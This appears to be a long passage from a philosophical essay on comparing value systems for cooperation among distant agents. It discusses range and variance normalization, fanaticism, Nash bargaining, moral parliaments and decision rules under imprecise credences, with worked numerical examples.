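Some philosophers hope to find the right scale in the content of the value systems. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) argues that how we compare moral theories should depend on what they claim and the reasons behind them. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) shows when this can work. In one of its examples, Inti can't decide whether animal suffering matters. She rates a neutral act at 0 and avoiding fish at −1 on either hypothesis, since she would be equally disappointed. She rates eating fish at 1 if animal suffering is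 negligible and −6 if it matters as much as human suffering. With equal credence in both hypotheses, eating fish averages −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she avoids it. Her numbers are comparable because she used her own disappointment as the unit for both hypotheses.

Another character is torn between the moral theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Even if each philosopher had left him a utility function, he would have no reason to think they had used the same unit. Comparing the values of distant agents is more like this character's problem than Inti's. The suffering reducer might find a common unit with someone who cares about both suffering and art, even without knowing how many such people there are. But she has no shared value to base a unit on with someone who cares only about art.

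### From 0 to 1

If value systems have no content in common, we can still look for a common scale in the pattern of numbers they assign to outcomes. Range normalization rescales every utility function to have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. We can apply it without knowing how many agents hold a value system, provided we know the best and worst possible outcomes by its standards. It fails for a utility function with no upper or lower limit, such as one that always counts another happy life as an improvement.

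Oesterheld argues that some agents would have no reason to accept this way of setting the weights. Suppose one agent cares overwhelmingly about a state of the world that he has a chance to attain in only one decision in 10,000. His stake is 1 in that decision and 0.01 in all the others. A second, equally powerful agent values good states of the world at 1 and bad states at 0. Every decision changes the probability of a good state by 0.5, so her stake is always 0.5. When they disagree, she gets her way 9,999 times out of 10,000. He could expect more from pursuing his own aims, unless the one remaining decision made up for all the rest.

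If you already know that range normalization favours you, the fact that you accept it is also poor evidence that the agents it harms will accept it. A rule has to appeal to both the agents it favours and those it harms to work as a superrational compromise.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find a similar problem for moral uncertainty. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolute theory were one in a hundred million.

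### An equal spread

Both examples depend on range normalization using only the extreme values. In 2013, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed equalizing variance instead, which measures how far a utility function's values typically lie from their average. This means dividing each utility function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If one view rates two options 4 and 1 and another rates them 3 and 4, the standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5, and dividing by them makes the gap between the options 2 on both views.

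In the rare-goal case, we can compare the agents by the average of their squared stakes, which is about 0.0002 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second. If we rescale both averages to 1, the second agent's stake becomes 1 in every decision, while the first agent's becomes 0.71 in ordinary decisions and 71 in the rare one. The second agent still has an advantage in ordinary decisions, but it is now small enough that modest changes in the stakes would often turn the decision in the first agent's favor.

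MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer two arguments that variance normalization gives views an equal say, one of them geometric. They treat each view as a point on a graph with an axis for each option, using the view's ratings as coordinates. A view that rates all options equally has no influence, and the standard deviation of a view's ratings measures how far it is from such indifference. But this depends on using straight-line distance. Another natural measure, the largest difference along any one axis, leads back to range normalization.

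Their other argument comes from the theory of voting. It concerns how much the final decision improves, by a view's own standards, when that view gets a tiny amount of extra credence. A view with a gap of 6 between two options is three times as likely to tip the decision as a view with a gap of 2, because the same extra credence moves the total three times as far. When it does tip the decision, the improvement by its standards is also three times as large, so the expected benefit is nine times as large. Equalizing the expected benefit therefore requires equalizing the average squared gap, which means equalizing variance. Treutlein describes the result as making everyone equally likely to change the decision, but equalizing that probability alone would mean equalizing the average gap, which is a different method.

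The proof's assumptions suit an agent who has almost no idea how common different values are. Before we add the view in question, each option must be as likely as any other to be in the lead, and no pattern of support can be ruled out. Whether one option is available must also be independent of which others are. These assumptions become less plausible as the agent learns more. If she knows that nearly everyone opposes suffering, one more vote against it will hardly ever change a decision, so equal variance no longer gives equal power.

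She also has to decide which options to include. If she rescales the views separately for each decision, every view has the same gap between the options whenever there are only two, so the choice becomes a simple vote. Suppose three equally credible views rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so her choices between pairs form a cycle. She would also have to treat a lie as equally serious for a Kantian and a utilitarian.

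For these reasons, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use one scale for all the decisions an agent might face, weighting each decision by the probability she would have given it before seeing any evidence. They admit that she will often be unable to calculate this scale. Distant agents face a bigger difficulty, because they would need to start from the same probabilities. But these are probabilities of facing particular decisions, so an agent can set the scale without knowing how common any value system is. She needs to estimate prevalence only afterwards, if she wants to multiply each rescaled utility function by the share of agents who hold it.

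*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online account of work with the same three philosophers, is less optimistic. It describes their search for a principled method of this kind as a failure in a certain sense, because they found none that was clearly best.

### Small weights and enormous stakes

Normalization also limits fanaticism, which occurs when a view with very little weight determines a decision because its stakes are so large. In an example from Szabo and colleagues, the firefighting robot has to choose between a room that may contain four people and a room in which one person has certainly collapsed. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory with a near-absolute duty to save anyone in immediate danger:

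| | Utilitarian rating | Duty-based rating | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room that may contain four people | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Room with one person in danger | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot saves the one person, as required by the theory in which it has 1% credence, and would do so even if that credence were only one in 9,000. In a compromise between distant agents, one agent in a billion could have the same influence if the numbers in her utility function were large enough.

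Normalization brings a view with enormous stakes in every decision down to the same level as other views, but it is less effective against a view with enormous stakes in very few decisions. Suppose a view is indifferent in all but one in a million decisions. To have the same average squared stake as a view whose stake is always 1, it must have a stake of 1,000 in that one decision. It would then outweigh everyone else there if about one in a thousand agents held it. This may be reasonable, since those agents defer to others in every other decision, but the weight of a rare value system could still matter a lot.

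Szabo and colleagues doubt that we should remove such differences by rescaling. They think large numbers represent the force of prohibitions such as international law's ban on torture, which applies whatever the consequences. They propose changing the rule for combining the ratings and suggest, among other alternatives, choosing the option with the highest median rating, weighting each theory by its credence. They prove that this rule is never fanatical. In the robot's case, the medians are the utilitarian ratings, −1 and −2, so the robot goes to the room that may contain four people.

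A median is attractive because an agent could often apply it knowing only which side has more than half the weight. But it can ignore stakes that ought to count. In the earlier example, someone with 49% credence that certain animals matter could benefit a human slightly by harming the animals massively. Under the median, she should go ahead, because she has 51% credence that the animals don't matter. A median also isn't a weighted sum, so anyone who adopts it must give up one of Harsanyi's premises, in this case that the compromise ranks gambles by expected utility.

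### Worse off than with no deal

Treutlein objects that variance normalization can leave someone worse off than if there had been no compromise. In his example, player 1 can keep what he has, or give it up at a cost of 1 to provide player 2 with 3. Player 2 can act normally or do something that costs player 1 3 and herself 1. The last column adds the players' utilities after variance normalization:

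| What they do | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Normalized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 keeps, 2 acts normally | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1 keeps, 2 does harm | −3 | −1 | −1.90 |
| 1 gives, 2 acts normally | −1 | 3 | 1.90 |
| 1 gives, 2 does harm | −4 | 2 | −0.63 |

Without a compromise, each player does what is best by their own standards, and both get 0. To normalize, Treutlein treats the four outcomes as equally likely, which makes the players' averages −2 and 1. He then divides by the sum of the squared deviations from the average, which is 10 for each player. The standard method divides by the standard deviation instead, which is about 1.58 for each. Because each figure is the same for both players, the choice of divisor doesn't affect which outcome wins. The normalized sum is highest when player 1 gives, which leaves him with −1.

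Player 1 could not have gained from any agreement, however, because 0 is already the best he can do. The example therefore shows that variance normalization may require a gift when there is nothing to trade, but not that it spoils a deal that could have helped both players. The example also depends on counting an act that neither player wants. If player 2 were certain never to do harm, keeping and giving would tie.

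The 101 civilizations are a better example, because both sides could gain. Art and suffering have the same range, and they have the same variance if every way of dividing resources is equally likely. Either method of normalization therefore gives them equal weights, which cuts the art lovers' total from 100 to 71.4. In the table, the art lovers gain from a deal only if art has more than about seven times the weight of suffering. Oesterheld makes the same point about equal weights with the example of a millionaire and a beggar. If their preferences get equal weight, the millionaire spends half of her money on the beggar's aims and gets little in return. Multiplying the normalized utilities by prevalence would solve this problem, but only for agents who know the prevalence.

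### Equal gains

Oesterheld suggests choosing the weights so that every party can expect to gain equally from the compromise. This also requires a common scale, but errors in the scale do less harm than they would in a plain sum. If we exaggerate one party's unit, we divide the gains differently, but everyone still gains something.

He acknowledges that "equal gains" could mean several things. With weights of 51 to 1, both value systems in the table gain about 0.98. But the art lovers contribute a hundred times the resources, and he thinks gains should probably be proportional to what each side contributes. Weights of 100 to 1 achieve this, since each side's total then rises by about 1%. If gains aren't proportional, someone whose values are common may have too little reason to join, especially if she knows that others who share them are already taking part.

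The size of the gain also depends on what we compare the compromise with. In the example of the ten civilizations, a civilization gains 11 from a compromise among all ten compared with no compromise at all. It loses 7 compared with staying out while the other nine compromise. It gains 2 if staying out would make each of the others 50 percentage points less likely to compromise. Oesterheld doesn't settle which comparison is right, and the last kind is hard to calculate.

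Sometimes no weights guarantee a gain for everyone. Suppose a third person joins the two who are sharing cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. If the weights favour one person for each flavour, at least one of the three gets nothing. If there is a tie, all three can get some, but the weights don't determine how much. For example, suppose we weight the newcomer's s + 2v by 2, the strawberry lover's 4s + v by 1, and the indifferent person's s + v by 4. With two strawberry cakes and four vanilla ones, the weighted sum is 24 whether the three get 4, 4 and 3 by their own standards or 8, 8 and 0. People who can't communicate would have no way to choose between these divisions.

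Equal gains are also hard to achieve when prevalence is unknown. Suppose everyone adopts weights of 100 to 1 because they believe 100 civilizations care about art, but there are only ten. The suffering reducers then get 0.11, when they could have had 1 without a compromise. Agents could aim for equal gains on average across the possibilities, but they would need to agree on how likely each possibility is. Treutlein would rather use a theory of bargaining to choose an outcome directly, then work out which weights it implies.

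## Can bargaining or an imagined parliament settle the compromise?

Bargaining theory is the part of economics that studies how people divide the gains from a deal. Its best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. You start from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal, and choose the feasible outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over that point.

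Treutlein applies the rule to Alice, who has 10 units of resources, and Bob, who has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns. If one person spends x units on them, Bob gets √(2x), so the first two units are worth 2 to him and the next two add 0.83. Bob's total is the sum of what he gets from Alice's spending and from his own.

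Without a deal, each spends everything on their own values, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Both can do better, because Bob's last units do little for him while Alice's first units would do a lot. In the best deals, each of them spends the same amount on Bob's values:

| Amount each spends on Bob's values | Alice gets | Bob gets | Product of their gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 3.46 | 0.60 |
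| 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.85 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2.25 | 10.5 | 4.24 | 0.54 |

The second row shows the Nash solution. If Alice and Bob had maximized the plain sum of their utilities instead, each would have spent only 0.5 units on Bob's values. Alice would have got 14 and Bob 2, which is less than he gets without a deal.

The rule also doesn't require a common scale. If we multiply Bob's numbers by 100, the plain sum is largest when all 15 units go to Bob, although his preferences haven't changed. The products in the table all become 100 times larger, so the second row still has the largest product. Adding a constant to Bob's utility makes no difference either, because it raises his disagreement point by the same amount.

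Once we have the outcome, we can work out the weights it implies. Alice and Bob would reach the second row by maximizing her utility plus about 1.92 times his.

### Why the product?

Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- Rescaling one party's utility function doesn't change the outcome.
- No feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
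- Removing an option that the rule wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

The last condition is open to dispute. If Alice's best possible result becomes unavailable, perhaps she should settle for less. A rival rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, accounts for this by giving each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

Treutlein objects that the rival rule goes wrong when several agents share a value system. Suppose three agents are dividing a surplus worth 1, and only two of them have the same values. The rival rule gives half to each value system, as if the two agents were one. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the agents' gains, so the shared value system's gain counts twice. If that gain is x, the product is x × x × (1 − x), which is largest when x is 2/3.

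Distant agents can't negotiate, so each also needs some reason to expect the others to choose the same rule. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate because it is simple and people would probably discover it early. Models of actual bargaining also support it. When two people take turns making offers, with a tiny chance each time that the talks break down, they end up close to the Nash solution. His literature searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its rival, though he admits that this may partly reflect Nash's fame and his solution having come first. The searches also cover only human research, which may not show what distant agents would choose.

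### When the shares are guesses

For a large population, Treutlein raises each type's gain to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. In the example where three quarters of agents belong to one type and one quarter to the other, the rule is to maximize:

(common type's result − 0.75)^0.75 × (rare type's result − 0.25)^0.25

The table compares this with other ways of dividing the same resources, which again have square-root returns.

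| Rule | Common type gets | Rare type gets |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Equal weights | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weights of 3 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Nash solution without the powers | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Nash solution with the powers | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Equal weights leave the common type worse off than it would be with no deal. Both versions of the Nash solution benefit everyone, but they require an estimate of how common each type is. Even the version without powers requires one, because the disagreement point depends on prevalence. Someone who refused to guess and treated the two types as equally common would end up with equal weights.

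The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose everyone follows the last row, but the true share of the supposedly common type is q. All agents divide their resources in the same way whatever their type, so the results are still 0.92 and 0.39. Without a deal, they would have been q and 1 − q. Both types therefore gain as long as q is between about 0.61 and 0.92. If the types are equally common, the supposedly rare one gets 0.39 with the deal and would have had 0.5 without it.

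If everyone thinks the share is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, the bargain is the same as if the share were certainly 0.75. Different estimates are more of a problem, because the two types then calculate different bargains. Suppose the common type correctly believes its share is three quarters, while the rare type believes the shares are equal and divides its resources evenly. The results are 0.87 and 0.47. Both types still gain, and they waste only about 1.4% of what they could have had by agreeing. Treutlein notes that the Nash solution is continuous, so small errors about the options or the disagreement point move it only slightly.

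Bargaining therefore removes the need for a common scale, but it still requires an estimate of how common each value system is. With bargaining, moderate errors in that estimate do fairly little harm, at least when both sides have a lot to gain.

### Threats and breakaway groups

In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is what happens if talks fail. Distant agents don't negotiate, so it is less clear what to compare the compromise with. The natural choice is the outcome where everyone pursues their own values, as in the examples so far, but an agent could try to bargain from a different point.

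In another of Treutlein's examples, two agents get 3 each if they both pursue their own values. Starting from there, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But if the second agent announces that without a deal she will do something that lowers the first agent's result to −3 and her own to 2, the Nash solution starts from those numbers instead. It then gives the second agent 4.75 and the first 2.5, which is less than the 3 he would have got without any bargaining.

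Nash defended this use of threats in 1953. Treutlein doubts that it is relevant to distant agents, who can't hear one another's threats, and he thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion anyway. But he proves that superrational reasoning alone doesn't exclude an outcome shaped by threats. Each agent could believe that departing from it would be a sign of others departing too, and then sticking to it would be best for everyone. The same is true of any outcome that all agents like at least as much as no deal, so superrationality can give agents a reason to keep to a compromise but doesn't determine which one.

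Some of the agents may also do better with a smaller deal among themselves. Suppose three agents get 3 each without a deal. The first two can help each other and the third, but the third can do little for them. The Nash solution gives the three agents about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, so the agent who contributes least gains most. If the first two ignore the third, they get 5 each. The first two therefore have no reason to stay in the larger compromise unless their choice is evidence that others will exclude them in turn.

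Sometimes, for every agreement that all the agents prefer to the natural starting point, some of them can do better by cooperating only with each other. In another example, three agents who pursue their own values get 5, 5 and 15, because what the first two do happens to benefit the third. An agreement could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two also share an aim, and by pursuing it together they get 8 each and leave the third with 5. No agreement can give the first two 8 each and the third 15.

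Treutlein suggests changing the disagreement point to what each agent could get if the others made the efficient deals that were worst for it, without using threats. The third agent would then start from 5. He proves that if contributions add up, there is always some agreement that no group can improve on for all its members when it expects outsiders to respond in that way. To find such an agreement, though, the suffering reducer would have to know which distant groups could do better alone, and that depends on what each type can do for every other type as well as how common the types are.

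### A parliament in one mind

Someone unsure which moral view is right can also treat her problem as a negotiation, with views in place of agents and credences in place of population shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), suggests imagining a parliament where delegates represent each view in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

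With ordinary voting, delegates who held 90% of the seats would have no reason to compromise. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on the result of a lottery.

His example is someone with 90% credence in egoism, the view that she should serve only her own interests, and 10% in utilitarianism. Suppose that giving away all her income would make her 100 units worse off and do 100 units of good. Giving away 12% would make her only 6 units worse off, since she would hardly miss the money, and do 12 units of good. If the delegates expect a lottery with a 10% chance of giving everything and a 90% chance of giving nothing, the egoists expect to lose 10 units and the utilitarians expect to gain 10, so both prefer the 12% donation. This resembles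 Bostrom's own conclusion, in which she gives some of her income to research on risks to humanity's survival and otherwise lives selfishly.

The trick works because the delegates are imaginary. Real distant agents would know that the majority always wins, so a majority would have no reason to make concessions. The agents could use a real lottery, but then they would have to accept its results.

Bostrom called the model a metaphor and said it was a bit underdetermined. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop it using the same pretend lottery, and try it on a woman called Kira who is choosing her dinner:

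| View | Delegates | Acceptable dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would eat the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine, which has 50% of her credence. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it.

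But linguine seems at least as likely. The 40 delegates who care only about human welfare and the 30 who care about vertebrates all prefer it to curry, the 20 who oppose pork can accept either, and only 10 object to it. The outcome depends on how strongly those 10 object and what they can offer the others, which the example doesn't specify.

### Credences as bargaining power

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces voting with the Nash bargaining solution to get definite answers, and sets each moral view's bargaining power equal to the credence in it. A disagreement point is even harder to find for moral views than for distant agents, because there is no fact about what would happen if the views failed to agree. The paper's candidates include the worst available result by each view's standards, a lottery in which each view decides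 with a probability equal to its credence, and doing nothing.

The choice of disagreement point can matter a great deal. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that insects can't suffer, and she can either devote her life to insects or carry on as before. If insects do suffer, the disagreement point is no worse than carrying on. If they don't, it is worse than carrying on by a thousand times the difference between her two options. Carrying on then offers no gain on the view that insects suffer, so the product is zero. Devoting her life to insects offers a gain on that view, and it hardly reduces the other view's gain, which is large under either option. Under this approach, she should therefore devote her life to insects because of a 1% credence that they can suffer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that their approach resists fanaticism better than maximizing expected choiceworthiness but isn't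 immune to it.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends dividing donations between causes when morally uncertain, as some large philanthropists seem to do. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a view on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a view on which the reverse is true. If the two views share a scale, each dollar is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 when spent on deworming and 2.6 when spent on soup kitchens. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, she should give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think she should give 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

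In an imagined marketplace, a representative of each view owns a share of a donor's money equal to the donor's credence in that view. If the representatives make no deal, each spends that share as the view recommends, and this outcome is the disagreement point. If they can all do better by making a deal, the Nash solution determines the terms. For example, if the donor is equally torn between a view that favours creating more people and one that opposes it, the representatives will give everything to a malaria charity that both consider worthwhile, rather than funding a fertility charity and a contraception charity that cancel each other out.

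When the good done rises in proportion to the money, the version with credences as powers can also divide a donation in proportion to credence. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it then equally favours a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to deworming and a 40% chance of giving everything to soup kitchens, because each view does equally well on average either way. They doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be as happy to toss a weighted coin, and they count this against the approach.

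Many choices can't be divided. If Jane has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, she must still either push him or not. Kaczmarek and two colleagues offer two solutions. She could hold a lottery weighted by her credence in each view, which would leave a 10% chance that she pushes him, or she could do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. One of the three finds tossing a coin in such cases plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

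### One decision or many?

The main objection to dividing resources through bargaining, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raised against their own approach, is that the answer can depend on how many decisions we consider together. They imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is equally torn between a utilitarian view and a common-sense one. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian rating and the second is the common-sense rating:

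| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin each time, because the two views favor opposite options. Two coin tosses make the four combinations of choices equally likely, so the average score is 0 on both views. If she considers the decisions together, she should let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk. This combination scores 9 on both views because it follows each view on the decision that matters more under that view.

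She would never miss such a deal if she considered every choice in her life at once, but nobody can do that. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their parliament faces the same dilemma. If it meets for every small decision, it can make a series of choices that all the delegates would prefer to swap for another. They recommend using common sense to decide when it should meet.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should bargain over whatever plans she can decide on now. She can easily decide on both choices together, so she should take the deal worth 9 to each view. This is reasonable advice for one person, but it makes the right compromise depend on how far ahead someone can plan. Distant agents may differ greatly in that ability, so they could calculate different bargains even if they all use the Nash solution.

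In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, in which we normalize the views first. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they instead call it an open question which is better.

### How many seats?

A parliament turns credences into influence, but it doesn't supply the credences. This is awkward when someone has never examined a view. She may have heard that a religious tradition forbids harming insects without having read any of its arguments. If she gives this view no seats, she treats it as certainly false. If she gives it one seat in a hundred, it gets a 1% chance in the pretend lottery or 1% of her money in the marketplace, and two seats would double either figure. Newberry and Ord note that she can enlarge the parliament to represent very small credences instead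 of rounding them down to zero, but she still has to choose the credences.

The number of seats she reserves for views she knows nothing about matters less. Suppose she gives 50 seats to utilitarians, 30 to Kantians and 20 to views she hasn't examined. If the 20 are as likely to support any proposal as to oppose it, they favour neither side, and the utilitarians still outnumber the Kantians by five to three. But most of the 20 would probably want her to find out what they recommend before she does anything irreversible, and if she leaves their seats empty, nobody has that reason to ask for a delay.

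Splitting a view into variants shouldn't win it more seats. If someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism distinguishes ten versions of it, utilitarians still hold 90 of 100 seats. They would gain seats only if she gave each version extra credence merely for being listed, which is the mistake of counting one religion as a thousand. Splitting could even hurt the utilitarians. If each version's nine delegates voted for a different act, ten egoist delegates could win the final vote, so the utilitarians would have to agree on one act first.

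Using credences as powers has the same advantage, since multiplying a gain to the power of 0.3 by itself gives that gain to the power of 0.6. In the marketplace, splitting a view doesn't change how much money its representatives have in total, but it can change the deal they make, because Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash solution without powers.

Suppose Jane has 60% credence that she should help to create more people and 40% that she should prevent it. Giving all her money to the fertility charity is worth 10 on the first view and −10 on the second. Giving it all to the contraception charity is worth −10 on the first and 10 on the second, and giving it all to the malaria charity is worth 3 on both. The Nash solution without powers gives about 12% of her money to the fertility charity and the rest to the malaria charity. If she divides the first view into two versions with 30% credence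 each that agree about all three charities, that view's gain counts twice in the product and the fertility charity's share rises to 21%. With credences as powers, the share is 17% however many versions she divides the view into.

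## How should an agent act when it cannot put a number on the weights?

Jane could divide her money between causes because she had a credence in each view. The suffering reducer may not have anything that precise. After thinking about evolution, surveys and her own case, she might say that other agents' values deserve between 20% and 80% of the weight in her decisions, and refuse to be more exact. If someone suggests 50%, she sees no more reason to accept that figure than 40% or 65%.

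Philosophers represent this state of mind with an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities rather than a single number. If the weights depend on how common value systems are, a range of credences about prevalence leads to a range of weights. Having a range is different from thinking that every number in it is equally likely, because someone who thought that could take the average and have a precise number.

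### Old ladies and bednets

Uncertainty about distant effects doesn't always require a range. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and could lead to an extra murderous dictator in the next century. But for every way helping could lead to one, there is an equally plausible way not helping could, so these possibilities cancel out and the person can decide based on the old lady's needs.

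Donating bednets is a harder case. Charity evaluators mainly count the young children whom the nets save from malaria. Saving children probably also makes the population larger for decades, and the good or harm from that could be greater than the nets' direct benefit. There are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, and it is unclear how to weigh them. The arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume that they cancel. Greaves calls this the complex problem of cluelessness. She tentatively explores imprecise credences as a way to describe it, though she allows that a rational person may have to settle on a number.

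Estimating how common a value system is is often like the bednet case. Evolution gives some reason to expect widespread concern about suffering and some reason to expect creatures to care only about their own, and nobody has a formula for weighing the two.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, draws a much stronger conclusion, that concern for everyone's welfare never justifies preferring one act to another. He argues that such a preference would require reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate one act higher. In his view, our understanding of the consequences is too coarse for that, partly because we haven't thought of every possibility. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, would still apply. But his conclusion would undermine the case for cooperation across the universe, which appeals to people who care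 about what happens everywhere.

One objection is that we can't list all the consequences of everyday choices either, yet we aren't clueless about how to make them. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday life we understand how things work and have a record of success, whereas people who try to do good on the largest scale keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions. This reply is fair for close decisions, but less convincing when one option looks a hundred times better than the other, unless the overlooked effects are likely to be both enormous and harmful.

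### Three acts

Suppose the suffering reducer gives others' values a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w, where w could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Act A scores 10 by her own values and 0 by others'. Act B scores 0 by her own and 10 by others'. Act C scores 4 by both.

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
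| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An act's regret at a given weight is how far its score falls below the best act's score at that weight. For example, when w is 0.8, A scores 2 and B scores 8, so A's regret is 6.

She could average the range to 0.5 and choose A or B, which each score 5 to C's 4. This method always gives an answer, and it fits Harsanyi's premises. But the average depends on how she describes her ignorance, as with other uses of the principle of indifference. She could also describe the same range as a ratio, from giving others a quarter as much weight as herself to giving them four times as much. If she treats all those ratios as equally likely, the average w is about 0.63, and B scores highest, at 6.3.

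Maximin means choosing the act whose lowest score is highest, which is C. It suits someone who can't accept a very bad result on any weight she takes seriously. It is also extremely cautious. If C scored only 2.1 by both sets of values, it would still be the maximin choice, although A would be better at every weight below 0.79.

Minimax regret means choosing the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. Unlike maximin, it takes account of what the agent gives up by playing safe, so the two rules can disagree. Suppose that, among the ten civilizations, the share with your values, q, is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. The average score if everyone pursues their own values is then between 1.9 and 4.6, while the compromise always scores 3. Maximin favours the compromise. Minimax regret favours pursuing your own values, because that could fall short of the better option by at most 1.1, while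 the compromise could fall short by 1.6. In this case the rule gives the same answer as assuming that q is 0.25, the midpoint of the range, so someone who adopts it to avoid picking a number in effect picks one by choosing where the range ends.

Maximality forbids an act only if some other act is better at every weight in the range. A is better than C when w is below 0.6, B is better than C when w is above 0.4, and A is better than B below 0.5 and worse above it. So all three acts are permissible. Greaves calls this the liberal criterion, and *A note against the maximality rule*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition, attributes the same rule to DiGiovanni. The rule is appealing because the suffering reducer never has to pretend to know more than she does, but it often permits nearly everything. Greaves also describes a restrictive criterion, which forbids an act if another is better at any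 weight in the range. That would forbid all three acts.

E-admissibility permits an act only if it is best at one or more of the weights. At every weight, either A or B scores at least 5, so C is never best and the rule excludes it. The argument for excluding C is that someone who chooses it can't name any weight that would justify her choice, though she might answer that she chose C because she couldn't put a number on the weights.

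Her answer is less persuasive if she can toss a coin between A and B. The coin scores 5 on average by each set of values, so it beats C at every weight. Maximality then rules out C too, and both maximin and minimax regret favour the coin. If many agents in her position toss coins independently, there is hardly any risk, because about half will do A and half will do B. An act that serves everyone moderately well is therefore attractive only if it does better than this division of labour, as C would if it scored 6.

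Maximality also makes her indecisive in a way that a tie would not. If w were exactly 0.5, raising A's score from 10 to 10.1 would settle the choice between A and B. With the range, B is still far better when w is 0.8, so the improvement doesn't settle the choice. She may therefore swap the improved A for B, and then B for the original A, which is plainly worse than what she started with. Such examples are called money pumps. DiGiovanni replies that they depend on the assumption that a later choice should ignore the options one has already given up. An agent who remembers the improved A can refuse the second swap.

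*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a reply to DiGiovanni, observes that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones. Yet under maximality, whether an option is ruled out can depend on where that line is drawn. When C scores 2.1, A beats it at every probability in the range except those between 0.79 and 0.8, and that exception is enough to stop A from ruling C out.

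### Choices that survive the whole range

The suffering reducer often doesn't need to choose between these rules. Suppose helping others loses her 1 by her own values and gains them g. Helping is worthwhile if w × g is greater than 1 − w, where w is the weight she gives to their values. At a weight of 0.2, g has to be more than 4, and at 0.8 it has to be more than 0.25. So helping is worthwhile at every weight in that range if g is more than 4, and at none of them if g is less than 0.25. She needs a better estimate of w only when g is between those figures. Her original choice had 100 at stake for others and 1 for her, which is far above the threshold of 4.

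Oesterheld recommends something similar for people who can't calculate a compromise. If a resource is only mildly useful to them but very valuable to other prominent value systems, they should make sure it goes to those value systems. In his commentary for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor writes that such a rule is unlikely to go wrong and makes sense even for people who reject ECL, though it is vague and would miss most of the possible gains. He suggests setting aside an hour a month to look for easy ways to help a value system picked at random.

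She still needs some idea of what others want. If 100 is at stake and her mistakes do no harm, understanding what others want one time in twenty is enough, because the expected benefit is 5. If a mistake would do as much harm as success would do good, she has to be right more than 52% of the time.

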